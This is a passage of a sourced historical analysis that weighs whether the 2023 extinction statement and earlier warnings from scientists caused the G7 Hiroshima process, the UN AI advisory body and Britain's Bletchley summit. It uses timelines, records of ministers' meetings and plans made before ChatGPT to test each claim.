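| 30 May | Extinction statement; first meeting of the Hiroshima process | Publication; meeting arranged earlier |
| 4 June | First press reports of a British summit | Latest likely date for the decision |
| 7 June | Britain announces the summit | Announcement |
| 18 June | Britain names the taskforce's chair and stresses safety research | Announcement |
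| 7 September | G7 digital ministers outline a code of conduct | Interim decision |
| 26 October | Sunak quotes the extinction statement; UN launches its advisory body | Speech; launch |
| 30 October | G7 code of conduct; American executive order | Publication |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley summit | Meeting |

All the warnings came before the launch of the UN body on 26 October. The UN must have decided to create it well before then, because it first had to collect and consider nominations. Only a record of when it made that decision could rule out any of the warnings as a cause. The dates are more useful for the G7 and Britain.

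### The G7 moved before the extinction statement

Fumio Kishida, Japan's prime minister, hosted the G7 in 2023. By 20 April he had told the Japanese news agency Kyodo that AI needed international rules and had confirmed that the leaders would discuss ChatGPT at Hiroshima in May, according to Inquirer Technology's *Japan PM Kishida Says G7 Summit Will Discuss ChatGPT* (2023).

In mid-April the Yomiuri Shimbun, a Japanese newspaper, obtained drafts of the declaration and action plans that officials had already prepared for the G7's digital ministers to adopt at the end of the month. According to its report, carried by Asia News Network (2023), the drafts included the aim of consistent AI rules across the group. European officials strongly resisted this. They seem to have feared that Japan and the United States, both cautious about regulation, would hold back the European Union's stricter plans.

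The ministers met in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April. The EU wanted to describe intergovernmental talks on AI rules as a long-term goal. At Japan's initiative, the ministers settled on "interoperability", which meant that each country could keep its own rules as long as those rules worked together. Negotiators had earlier considered a phrase about assessing AI models under common standards, but the ministers left it out.

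Kishida then named the process before the leaders had agreed to it. Sim (2023), in *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima*, reported that on Monday 15 May, five days before the communiqué of 20 May, he said he wanted to drive a "Hiroshima AI Process". Sam Altman of OpenAI called for regulation in the US Senate on 16 May, a day too late to have given Kishida the idea. But Altman had met Kishida in Japan in April, so the dates do not rule out company influence in general.

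The extinction statement cannot have caused the leaders' decision, which came ten days earlier. It also cannot have prompted the first meeting of the Hiroshima process. The Hindu (2023) dates that meeting to 30 May, the day the statement came out, and governments on three continents would have needed to arrange it beforehand. The claim that the statement set off the international response to AI is therefore wrong about one of the three initiatives.

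The pause letter also came early enough to have had an influence. It made the news on 29 March, about two weeks before the Yomiuri obtained its drafts and three before Kishida confirmed the agenda. Two weeks is enough time to add a sentence to a draft or an item to an agenda. An earlier draft could help show whether the letter had any effect. If the policy on consistent rules was already in a text written before 22 March, the letter was not the reason for it. If the policy first appeared in April, the letter would remain a possible cause, along with GPT-4 and Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT.

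The Yomiuri's account of the drafts gives little support to the idea that the letter shaped them. It says the policy on consistent rules was meant to balance the protection of intellectual property and personal data against the risk of excessive regulation, at a time when some members were quickly tightening their rules on ChatGPT. The negotiators dropped the phrase about common standards for assessing models, which was closer to the letter's request for outside audits. The letter could still have helped put AI on the leaders' agenda without anyone adopting its demands.

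But Kishida had also encountered generative AI independently of the letter. In March, Sim reports, an opposition lawmaker used ChatGPT to write a parliamentary question to Kishida about a Covid-19 bill, along with the answer he was likely to give. The lawmaker then told him that ChatGPT's answer was more sincere than his own. On 9 May an AI expert spoke to him in an imitation of his own voice. Two days later, at the first meeting of Japan's AI Strategy Council, Kishida mentioned deepfakes and privacy leaks as risks. He could have become interested in generative AI through incidents like these without reading the scientists' letter, though they don't show why he wanted the Hiroshima process.

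### The code of conduct came late enough

The extinction statement could have influenced what the Hiroshima process later produced. The working group did not meet until 30 May, so it did all its work after the statement was public.

The scope also changed in those months. In May the leaders had asked for discussions on generative AI. By 7 September the digital ministers had the outline of a code of conduct for developers of "advanced AI systems", a term that covered generative AI and foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reported in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting* (2023) that the ministers considered the code urgent.

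If the extinction statement influenced the G7 at all, it may have been through this shift from one kind of product to the most capable systems in general. The statement's signatories were worried about what such systems might become, whereas the leaders' list in May covered copyright, transparency and disinformation. But the shift has other possible explanations. The ministers based their list of risks on an OECD report. Britain had also announced a summit on frontier systems by then, which might have affected the G7's wording even if the statement had no influence on the summit. The ministers also remained interested in disinformation and planned research on ways to identify it when AI had produced it.

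### Britain's change of tone in May

Britain published its white paper on AI regulation on 29 March (Institute for Government, 2023), the day the pause letter made the news. A white paper takes far longer than a week to write, so the letter cannot have shaped this one. The paper set out what the government called a "pro-innovation" approach, under which existing regulators, rather than a new one, would deal with AI in their own fields.

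The UK government had decided to create a Foundation Model Taskforce before the date on the pause letter. It announced £100 million for the taskforce on 24 April, less than five weeks after that date, but its release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, mentions that the government had first announced the taskforce the month before, in its Integrated Review Refresh. That review of foreign and defence policy came out on 13 March, nine days before the date on the letter and one day before GPT-4. The letter might still have affected the size of the budget or the wording of the April release.

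The April release was mostly about economic growth and public services. Ministers wanted Britain to have its own "sovereign" capability in foundation models, and they modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Covid-19 vaccines. They also promised to make Britain a standard bearer for AI safety, but the release described safety largely as a way to give businesses and the public enough confidence to use the technology, and it did not mention extinction.

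Sunak had begun to sound more cautious about AI before the G7 leaders agreed their communiqué, and well before the extinction statement. He told reporters in Japan that companies should develop AI "safely and securely and with guardrails in place". Bloomberg's report of the remarks, *Sunak Strikes Cautious Tone on AI in Call for G-7 Regulation* (2023), is timestamped 9 pm GMT on 18 May. That was early morning on 19 May in Hiroshima, the day the summit opened, though the remarks are sometimes dated after the summit. Sunak had already discussed AI regulation with other leaders at a Council of Europe summit earlier that week.

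On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their joint statement, in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), says they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Governments can edit web pages, but LBC's *Sunak and AI leaders discuss ‘existential threats’ and disinformation fears* (2023) went online with that phrase in its headline at 9.54 that evening. The extinction statement came out six days later.

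Some critics of the extinction statement noticed this at the time. On 30 May, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) observed in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that Downing Street had already invoked extinction risk that year and that a White House strategy document had mentioned it. The document was probably the new American plan for AI research, which a Center for AI Safety newsletter quotes as calling for work on "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The newsletter rightly presents the plan as a sign that policymakers were paying attention, but they were already doing so before the Center published its statement.

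The extinction statement therefore did not introduce Downing Street to the idea that AI might threaten human existence. But the sentence of 24 May shows only that the risk was discussed, not who raised it or whether Sunak took it seriously. He may have begun to care about it only in June, after hundreds of experts had signed the statement.

### When did Britain decide to hold a summit?

By 24 May the British government had publicly linked AI to existential threats. The joint statement of that day said that AI safety would increasingly be an international effort, "as agreed at the G7", and that Britain was well placed to lead the discussion, but it did not mention a summit. The idea of a summit was already public, since Inquirer Technology had reported on 20 April that the European Union was calling for one on how to control AI development.

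On 31 May, the day after the extinction statement, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) still described the British government as "keenly light touch". Hayward wrote that the United States had turned down British requests for a joint technology council like the one it had with the EU. He did not mention a summit, which suggests that the plan was not yet widely known in Westminster, but is weak evidence that it did not exist. The press began reporting on a summit on 4 June, and the official announcement followed on 7 June.

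If the extinction statement caused Sunak's decision, he must have made it within about five days, between 30 May and the first reports. This is possible, because prime ministers can decide things in an afternoon, and the announcement shows some signs of haste. The UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) promises a summit "this autumn" but gives no date, venue or guest list.

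Other details suggest longer preparation. The release mentions talks at the G7 and in Downing Street that took place before the statement. It also includes supportive quotations from Hassabis, Amodei and a Microsoft executive, and Sunak was due to discuss AI with President Biden in Washington that day. The quotations and the meeting with Biden would not take months to arrange, but five days would be quick. According to one later account, the invitation to the summit dates from the meeting of 24 May. If that account is right, the extinction statement fails the hoop test as a cause of the summit, and could only have affected its subject, guests or final text.

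The release mentions the extinction statement near the top, saying that "dozens of leading experts" had warned the week before that AI could endanger humanity. Sunak had also responded to the statement on social media, writing that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. So he knew about the statement when he announced the summit. But the mention doesn't show that the statement prompted the summit, because an official could have added the sentence to a finished draft in a few minutes, and it would have been odd to announce a summit on AI safety that week without mentioning the week's biggest news on the subject.

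The gap of only eight days between the statement and the announcement adds only a little to the case that the two were connected. So short a gap would be a striking coincidence if they were unconnected and Sunak could have announced the summit on any day that year. But he announced it on a visit to Washington, where a British prime minister hopes to have something to announce. Whether the summit was agreed on 24 May, before the statement, or on 1 June, after it, the announcement could have waited for the visit on 7 June. The timing of the visit therefore explains the gap about as well as the statement does.

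### Could the statement have worked before it was public?

A defender of the extinction statement can reply that people knew of it before 30 May. Some must have, because more than 350 had signed it by the day of publication, and the Center for AI Safety verified signatories by email or personal contact, which takes time.

Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that a few well-known experts, including Hinton, saw the statement first, and that it then reached several of the major AI laboratories, where some employees signed it. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, later told Canadian members of parliament that he had initiated the statement in 2023, but he did not say in which month.

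The three company heads who met Sunak on 24 May were all among the signatories six days later. The dates do not rule out that one of them had already seen the text and mentioned it in Downing Street.

However, nobody has produced evidence of it, such as an email sending the draft to Downing Street. Roose describes the text going from scientists to laboratories and does not mention governments.

The mention of "existential threats" on 24 May is also easy to explain without the draft. That same week, Altman and two colleagues published a proposal for an international AI safety body similar to the agency that oversees nuclear energy. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced such fears only in private. People who already held these views could have raised them with a prime minister without the 22-word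 draft.

If the text did reach Sunak early through one of the company heads, the companies' access to Downing Street would deserve at least some of the credit, and publication would have played no part.

The case that scientists' warnings influenced the language of 24 May is stronger if it relies on the earlier warnings instead of the extinction statement. By then the pause letter had been in the news for eight weeks, and Hinton's warnings for about three. Either could have made Downing Street more willing to talk about existential threats, and the order of events doesn't rule this out.

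### Why dates cannot rank the remaining causes

An early cause passes this kind of hoop test more easily than a late one. ChatGPT came before every decision in the table, so it passes every time, and so do the international plans that governments had made before its release. The extinction statement fails for the Hiroshima launch because it appeared afterwards, at the end of May, but its date is not evidence of how persuasive it was. Even if ministers had ignored ChatGPT until scientists raised the alarm, ChatGPT would still pass the test more often than the statement.

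The order of events would also be the same whether ChatGPT influenced ministers directly or through the pause letter. ChatGPT's release came first, then the letter, then the decision. Only evidence of what ministers read and heard between the release and the decision could distinguish these explanations.

Governments can also influence scientists. A warning published just before a government acts may have come out then because the government was already interested. The Center for AI Safety noted in the introduction to its statement that policymakers were among those increasingly discussing the risks of AI. Kishida had made it known in April that the G7 leaders would discuss ChatGPT in May, so anyone with a warning to publish that spring could expect governments to be paying attention.

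When Britain announced its taskforce in April, the main purpose was to build British capability and spread the use of AI. On 18 June the government appointed the investor Ian Hogarth as chair and said that safety research would be a key focus in the months before the summit, according to the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hinton's departure from Google, the G7 summit, the meeting with the company heads, the extinction statement and the decision to hold a summit all came between the two announcements. Any of these could have contributed to the new emphasis on safety, and their order does not show which mattered most.

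## Plans made before ChatGPT

Governments would still have had a lot of work to do on AI policy in 2023 without ChatGPT or scientists' warnings. EU lawmakers were working through a law on AI, the British government was late with a white paper it had promised for 2022, and the Council of Europe was drafting a treaty. The UN Secretary-General had promised an advisory body that did not yet exist.

Documents from before November 2022 therefore give a baseline for judging what ChatGPT and the warnings added. They explain much of what the UN and the EU did in 2023 and some of the G7's approach, but very little of what happened at Bletchley.

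### Principles for trustworthy AI

The OECD had worked on AI policy since 2016. In 2018 it set up a group of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions and elsewhere. In May 2019 its member countries adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its five principles cover inclusive growth, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed principles drawn from it at their summit in Osaka.

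The OECD countries had asked for a report on the recommendation after five years, so a review was due in 2024 regardless of later events. They revised the definition of an AI system early, on 8 November 2023, six days after the Bletchley summit ended, partly to make clear that it covered systems that generate content. The full revision in May 2024 added passages on disinformation in the context of generative AI, and on making sure that people can safely override or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The first addition looks like a response to ChatGPT and the second is closer to the scientists' concerns, though officials could have had either idea without reading a warning.

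The Global Partnership on AI also predates ChatGPT. Canada and France announced an international panel on AI before the 2018 G7 summit, and the G7 leaders acknowledged their proposal for the partnership in 2019, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded it in June 2020. The founders included every G7 country but not China. The UK Government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) appeals to "shared democratic values" and gives the partnership's experts four subjects: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. It does not mention the dangers of the most capable models, though these could have fitted under responsible AI.

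Two other organisations were working on AI ethics and human rights. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021, with China among its member states. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, studied whether a treaty on AI was feasible, started drafting one in 2022 and adopted it in 2024.

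### What Japan brought to the G7

Japan had promoted AI principles during its previous G7 presidency, in 2016, and had hosted the Osaka summit in 2019. In November 2022, about a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it took over the chair of the Global Partnership. The G7's digital ministers would therefore very likely have discussed AI in 2023 anyway. The drafts the Yomiuri Shimbun obtained in April, which aimed for consistent rules, would have been unsurprising at such a meeting.

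The Hiroshima process went further, because heads of government ordered it, limited it to generative AI and wanted discussions within the year. No Japanese plan for anything similar is known from before ChatGPT was released, and few politicians were talking about generative AI then.

The older plans help explain how the G7 worked so quickly. It could draw on the OECD and the Global Partnership because both were already working on AI. Without them, the G7 would have struggled to agree on a code of conduct in five months.

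### The UN body that Guterres promised in 2020

The United Nations launched its Roadmap for Digital Cooperation in June 2020. In it, António Guterres wrote that he intended to establish "a multi-stakeholder advisory body on global artificial intelligence cooperation". His reasons were that developing countries were largely absent from the main AI forums, that more than 160 sets of AI principles existed with no common platform to connect them, and that public authorities needed more expertise. The dangers he named in the passage on AI included autonomous weapons and deepfakes.

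In its 2023 call for nominations, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, the UN described the body as "initially proposed in 2020" and "now being formed". So neither ChatGPT nor the warnings gave the UN the idea.

They may have rescued it, though. In April 2021 the UN was still consulting on the proposal, according to the United Nations' *Implementing the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2021). The next progress report, the United Nations' *Implementing the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2022), came out in July 2022 and does not mention the advisory body. It does mention another body recommended in the roadmap, a leadership panel for the Internet Governance Forum, which Guterres was about to appoint. It mentions AI regulation only as something the Global Digital Compact might promote.

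The omission is weak evidence that the plan had stalled. Officials could have left an active proposal out of a 12-page update, but they would have been more likely to leave out a stalled one. Fourteen months after that update, the UN had closed nominations for the AI body and was choosing its members. ChatGPT, the warnings, or the timetable for the compact could have revived the plan. Governments were to agree the compact at a Summit of the Future, which the UN had proposed for 2023. By the time the body was launched, the UN was preparing to hold the summit in 2024, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Launches Advisory Board to Support AI Governance*.

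The design of the advisory body also changed. In 2020 Guterres wanted members from governments, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups, who would advise him, share good practice and exchange views on standards. The United Nations instead appointed 39 people to serve in a personal capacity and gave them 12 months to recommend how the world should govern AI. A small group of experts with a deadline suits a more urgent problem, but ChatGPT could have created that urgency as easily as the scientists' warnings.

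### The EU was already regulating general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act shows unusually clearly what ChatGPT added to an older plan, although it is not one of the three initiatives. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, following up a 2020 white paper (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). National governments agreed their position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot can hardly have influenced it. Three days later, ETCentric's *European Council Weighs in on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) reported that the European Parliament would probably produce its version in the first half of 2023. The Parliament did so in June, and the two sides reached a provisional deal in December, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024).

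*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) argues that ChatGPT caught European policymakers off guard and led to significant changes in the Act. It identifies the most important change as a separate set of rules for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that people can use for many tasks. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) similarly write in their history of British AI policy, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, that the Parliament added references to general-purpose systems in June 2023.

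But general-purpose AI was in the draft law before ChatGPT existed. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) shows that France, which chaired the national governments' negotiations in the first half of 2022, proposed a definition that covered systems that answer questions, translate, and generate audio and video. The governments' December text had a new title on general-purpose AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*.

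The Parliament then added specific obligations for foundation models. Later in the negotiations, lawmakers added a category for general-purpose models that posed a "systemic risk". Ritchie and colleagues write that this category at first covered models whose training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold only a handful had reached. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* is therefore right that the law changed after ChatGPT, but overstates how much of the change was new. The EU would have had an AI law without ChatGPT or the warnings, and probably one with some rules for general-purpose systems. It is much less clear that the law would have included special rules for the most powerful models.

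### British policy before Sunak

In their history for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, Ritchie and colleagues date concern in Britain about catastrophic risks from AI to around 2012. The people they name are scientists and philosophers, such as Stephen Hawking and Nick Bostrom. Politicians and regulators were worried about other things. In 2016 a House of Commons committee raised the problem of bias in AI systems. Two years later a House of Lords committee considered the prospect of superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

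The government came closer to the scientists' concerns in its National AI Strategy of 2021, a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". Its discussion of regulation was mostly about bias, transparency and jobs, but a section at the end proposed future work on catastrophic risks. So some officials had thought about these risks, and persuaded ministers to publish something on them, more than a year before ChatGPT.

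It had little visible effect on the next policy paper, in July 2022, in which the government told regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks" and to prefer guidance and voluntary measures to new burdens. The government also wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology, which would have left the developers of powerful models largely unregulated. Ministers took this position four months before ChatGPT and kept to it in the white paper of March 2023, in which they called specific rules for foundation models premature.

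Ritchie and colleagues have an interest in the subject. Markus Anderljung was the lead author of a 2023 paper on regulating the most advanced models, and an organisation like theirs might be expected to find early signs that governments shared its concerns. They found few such signs, which makes their account more convincing.

### Two earlier plans for a summit in London

In April 2018 the Lords committee recommended that the UK government convene an AI summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree a common framework for the ethical development and use of AI. In its formal reply that June, the government listed new AI bodies and funding but did not say whether it would hold a summit. Ritchie and colleagues write that the idea "eventually came to pass" at Bletchley, but given that reply, this is true only in a loose sense.

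Boris Johnson then had a similar idea, which he may have borrowed. In *PM speech to the UN General Assembly*, Johnson (2019) invited UN members to a summit in London the following year. He wondered whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink eyed terminators", but the speech was about emerging technology in general, including smart cities, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. His main fear was that governments would use such technology for surveillance and censorship, and he wanted countries to agree on principles to protect freedom and privacy. ITPro's *Boris Johnson summons world leaders for tech summit* noted that he gave few details. The pandemic began a few months later, and London hosted no such summit in 2020.

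In November 2021 Britain did host a smaller event, the Future Tech Forum, at the Science Museum in London. The UK Government's *Future Tech Forum Chair's Report* describes it as a commitment of Britain's G7 presidency that year, which suggests it was not a reduced version of Johnson's plan. According to the UK Government's *Future Tech Forum* (2021), the guests came from more than 20 "like-minded democratic countries". They discussed climate change, health, data and the internet. The summary of their discussions mentions AI once, as a technology that could improve health care.

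These plans support a rival explanation, which is that British politicians wanted to host the world's discussion of new technology well before Sunak took office. The scientists' warnings are therefore not needed to explain why he wanted to lead on AI. But if he had simply revived an old plan, we would expect a summit on ethics or a meeting of democracies about technology and freedom, and the Bletchley summit was neither. No British plan from before 2023 for a summit on the most capable models has come to light. The closest is the closing section of the 2021 strategy, which proposed only further work.

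### What was new in 2023

The table compares the older plans with what governments and the UN produced.

| Initiative | Plans before ChatGPT | Result | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN advisory body | A body of governments, companies and other organisations to advise on AI cooperation (2020) | 39 experts appointed for 12 months | Individual members and a deadline |
| EU AI Act | Rules based on how people use AI (2021), with a title on general-purpose systems (2022) | Provisional deal in December 2023 | Duties for foundation models and a category for systemic risk |
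| Hiroshima process | OECD principles and the Global Partnership on AI | A code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | Orders from national leaders and a focus on generative, then advanced, AI |
| Bletchley summit | A summit on AI ethics (2018) or emerging technology (2019) | A summit on frontier AI | Catastrophic risk, government testing of models, and China's attendance |

Testing AI before release was only partly new. The Commission's 2021 proposal already required companies to assess high-risk systems before selling them. That year Britain also published a roadmap for a private industry that would check AI products. In these plans, companies tested a product for a particular use. At Bletchley, governments agreed to take part in testing general models for dangerous abilities, and Britain set up a public institute to do it. This was closer to the outside audits requested in the pause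 letter than to anything in the older British plans, but that does not show that officials took the idea from the letter.

Ritchie and colleagues call Bletchley the first time that all the leading AI nations had signed a joint commitment to address global AI risk. China and the United States had already endorsed the G20 principles in 2019, so the commitment on risk was the new part. Inviting China was also a change for Britain, which had invited only democracies in 2021. Some Conservatives objected, but Sunak's team thought an agreement would mean far less without China.

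The summit's subject probably made China's invitation easier to defend. A government worried about a catastrophe that could start in any country has good reason to include China, even if it would have good reason to leave China out of talks on making AI reflect democratic values. So if the warnings helped determine the subject, they may also have affected the guest list.

### How often governments carried out their plans

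Governments' record suggests that not everything they had planned by 2022 would have arrived in 2023. The OECD took about a year after agreeing to form an expert group to adopt its recommendation, and Canada and France needed two years to turn their panel into the Global Partnership. The British white paper was late, the UN's advisory body took more than three years, and neither of the London summits took place as proposed.

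Of these plans, the AI Act had the best chance of progress in 2023, because it had a published text, a legal procedure and lawmakers already working on it. The Secretary-General had publicly promised a UN body, but by July 2022 it had no visible timetable. It would probably have appeared eventually, perhaps to help with the Global Digital Compact, but the 2020 roadmap doesn't explain why it launched in October 2023. The claim that the 2023 initiatives merely continued earlier plans is therefore strong for the EU law and for the existence of a UN body, weaker for the body's timing and weaker still for the Hiroshima process, and it fails for the subject of the Bletchley summit.

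Britain's plans and strategies from before ChatGPT are a poor guide to what Rishi Sunak would have done without the chatbot, because they came from earlier governments, including Boris Johnson's. Sunak succeeded Liz Truss as prime minister on 25 October 2022, only five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He had strong connections in Silicon Valley and wanted technology to revive a weak economy, so he might eventually have taken up AI anyway.

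## Records of meetings, advisers and company lobbying

Whoever persuaded Rishi Sunak to hold a summit must have reached him, or someone he listened to, before the press began reporting on it on 4 June 2023. Some of these contacts are on record because British departments publish quarterly lists of the people their ministers meet. The most important entry for the case that scientists influenced him is in a list from the Cabinet Office (2023). It shows that Alex Burghart, a junior minister there, met Geoffrey Hinton on 18 May to "Discuss AI risks", and it names no company.

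The lists give each meeting's date, a name and a few words on its purpose, but do not record what anyone requested. Britain's register of lobbyists is even less useful, because it covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so a chief executive who visits Downing Street does not appear in it. American companies must report what they spend on lobbying, and *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) puts the total for Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at nearly $69 million in 2022, 5 per cent more than the year before. But the figure covers lobbying on every subject, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of 2022.

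### What leaders discussed with company heads

Sam Altman met Fumio Kishida in Tokyo on 10 April. A Japanese government spokesman said they had discussed the merits of AI and risks including privacy and copyright infringement, according to Arab News (2023). Altman told reporters he was considering opening an office in Japan. Italy had just banned ChatGPT over privacy, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for friendlier governments.

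The meeting may have made Kishida keener to raise AI with the other G7 leaders, and within ten days he confirmed that he would. But Altman did not put AI on the G7's agenda. According to a Kyodo report that LatestLY carried that day, the digital ministers were already expected to discuss the dangers of AI in late April. Kishida's government also took advice from academics. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs its AI Strategy Council, according to the Government of Japan.

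On 4 May Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. According to the White House (2023), American officials wanted to share their own concerns, and President Biden dropped in to tell the companies that they must make their products safe before releasing them. They discussed openness about AI systems, how to test them and how to protect them from attack. The risks the officials listed included national security, civil rights, privacy and jobs, but not extinction. In this account the government makes the requests and the companies agree to keep talking. However, governments write these summaries themselves and have little reason to publicise what companies ask for.

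Later that month Altman toured foreign capitals, meeting President Macron in Paris the day before he saw Sunak. He and two OpenAI colleagues had just proposed an agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits and restrict how companies used them. Weaker models would be exempt. One of the colleagues, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist and a former student of Hinton's, so the proposal was both a scientist's warning and a company's view of whom governments should regulate.

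Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei met Sunak and his technology secretary, Chloe Smith, on 24 May. They discussed existential threats, voluntary safety measures the companies were considering, and ways for countries to cooperate on regulation, according to the UK government. The companies agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce. The official account does not mention any requests from the companies. Two days later Sunak met Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) lists growth, regulatory guardrails and international collaboration as subjects, but not existential threats, although Alphabet also owns DeepMind.

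| Date (2023) | Who met | Subjects on record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Altman and Kishida | Merits of AI, privacy, copyright |
| 4 May | Heads of four AI companies and Harris | Openness, testing, security |
| 18 May | Hinton and Burghart | "AI risks" |
| 24 May | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Sunak | Disinformation, national security, existential threats, voluntary measures |
| 26 May | Pichai and Sunak | Growth, guardrails, international collaboration |

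Only one of the four company meetings has a record that mentions existential threats. Meeting with companies did not by itself lead governments to talk about extreme risks. Altman's meeting with Kishida, for example, was followed by a G7 process that started with copyright and disinformation. Either Altman raised different worries in London, or the British government was more willing to hear and publish them.

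### What Sunak told the appointments committee

In 2025 Sunak wanted to become a paid adviser to Anthropic. As a former minister he had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which looked for conflicts of interest. Its reply, *Business Appointment Application* (2025), calls him "the driving force behind the AI Safety Summit". It records that he met Anthropic once as prime minister, at the 24 May roundtable, and may also have come across the company at large events such as the summit. Sunak said he had never met Anthropic alone, and the Cabinet Office confirmed this. The committee found no suggestion that he had taken any decision in the hope of a job.

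The letter is good evidence that Anthropic did not secure the summit through private meetings with the prime minister. It is much weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, because the committee was examining one company and had no reason to list Sunak's meetings with OpenAI or DeepMind. The letter also leaves out what Anthropic told his advisers.

The phrase "driving force" supports the view that the summit was Sunak's own project rather than one officials pressed on him. But the committee was judging whether a job was proper, so it had no need to investigate where the idea for the summit came from. A prime minister can also drive a project that somebody else suggested. Sunak mentioned his Stanford business degree and his years of investing in technology companies, which might have made him receptive to both scientists and executives.

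### How the warnings reached Downing Street

Dunn (2026) gives the fullest account of the advisers in *The silent coup*, a magazine investigation based on dozens of mostly anonymous interviews. Its central figure for 2023 is Henry de Zoete, who had campaigned for Brexit with Dominic Cummings, later Boris Johnson's chief adviser, and had worked with Altman in Silicon Valley. When de Zoete arrived in Downing Street, he told Simon Case, the head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing. He then arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing.

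If this is right, British officials heard a serious warning about AI in private, from the companies themselves. The date of that warning is uncertain. Dunn writes that de Zoete arrived in 2022. His official biography, the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*, dates his work as the prime minister's AI adviser to 2023 and 2024, though he had sat on the Cabinet Office's board since 2020. If the White House visit was the meeting of 4 May, the British briefing came at least a month after the pause letter became news, and in the American account of that meeting, officials warned the companies. If the visit was earlier, the companies' private warning, rather than the letter, could have first caused Downing Street's concern.

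Dunn also reports that Altman met Sunak in early 2023 and played him a convincing fake of his own voice, and that Hassabis briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat. The fake voice demonstrated what existing products could do, so it belongs with the ChatGPT shock more than with the warnings. Hassabis's briefing is closer to a scientific warning, though he also headed a company with a large stake in the policy. Without knowing the month of the briefing, we can't tell whether it came before the decision to hold a summit.

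Dunn places Hinton's meeting with Burghart "shortly after" ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but the Cabinet Office lists it almost six months after the launch. Unless there was also an earlier meeting, someone misremembered the date. A similar error in the date of the company briefings could reverse the order of events.

Hinton's meeting is nevertheless the clearest known case of a scientist warning a minister with no company representatives present. He had left Google by then. Someone at the meeting told Dunn that Hinton had said superintelligence carried huge risks, and that his more pressing worry was persuasion. Hinton reportedly argued that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol with tweets, so a superintelligence on social media might get people to do almost anything.

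The meeting cannot easily explain Sunak's call for "guardrails", which he made in Japan at about the same time. Burghart had time to pass the warning on before Downing Street talked of existential threats six days after the meeting, but no published record shows that he did. Ministers would probably have agreed to see the world's best-known AI scientist that month whether or not his warning later changed policy, so the meeting is only weak evidence that the warnings were necessary.

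Some warnings had reached Downing Street years earlier. James Phillips, a neuroscientist, went to work there after Cummings advertised in 2020 for "weirdos and misfits" with scientific skills. Phillips (2023) writes in *Mind games* that his team often spoke to AI researchers, some of them frightened by what they were building. Researchers at technology companies told the team that they were much closer to superintelligent AI than the public debate suggested. They were hardly delivering a company message. Phillips gives their fears as the reason for the summit, but this doesn't explain why no government called one during the several years in which Downing Street could hear such fears.

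### The Blair–Hague report and the taskforce

In June 2023 the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague published *A New National Purpose*, a report on AI that Phillips had co-written (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023). It recommended that the government dissolve the AI Council, its group of outside advisers, and have the taskforce report directly to the prime minister. It also proposed Sentinel, a national laboratory that would research and test safe AI and could become the "brain" of a British and perhaps an international regulator. The report called for Britain and its allies to push for a United Nations framework on urgent safeguards.

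A report published in June can hardly have given Sunak the idea of a summit, though its proposals may have been shared earlier and could certainly have influenced what came next. The report complained that Britain depended too much on DeepMind, which it described as US-owned, and called for far more public computing power, so it was not simply repeating what AI companies wanted. But Dunn writes that the main funder of Blair's institute is the foundation of Larry Ellison, the American technology entrepreneur.

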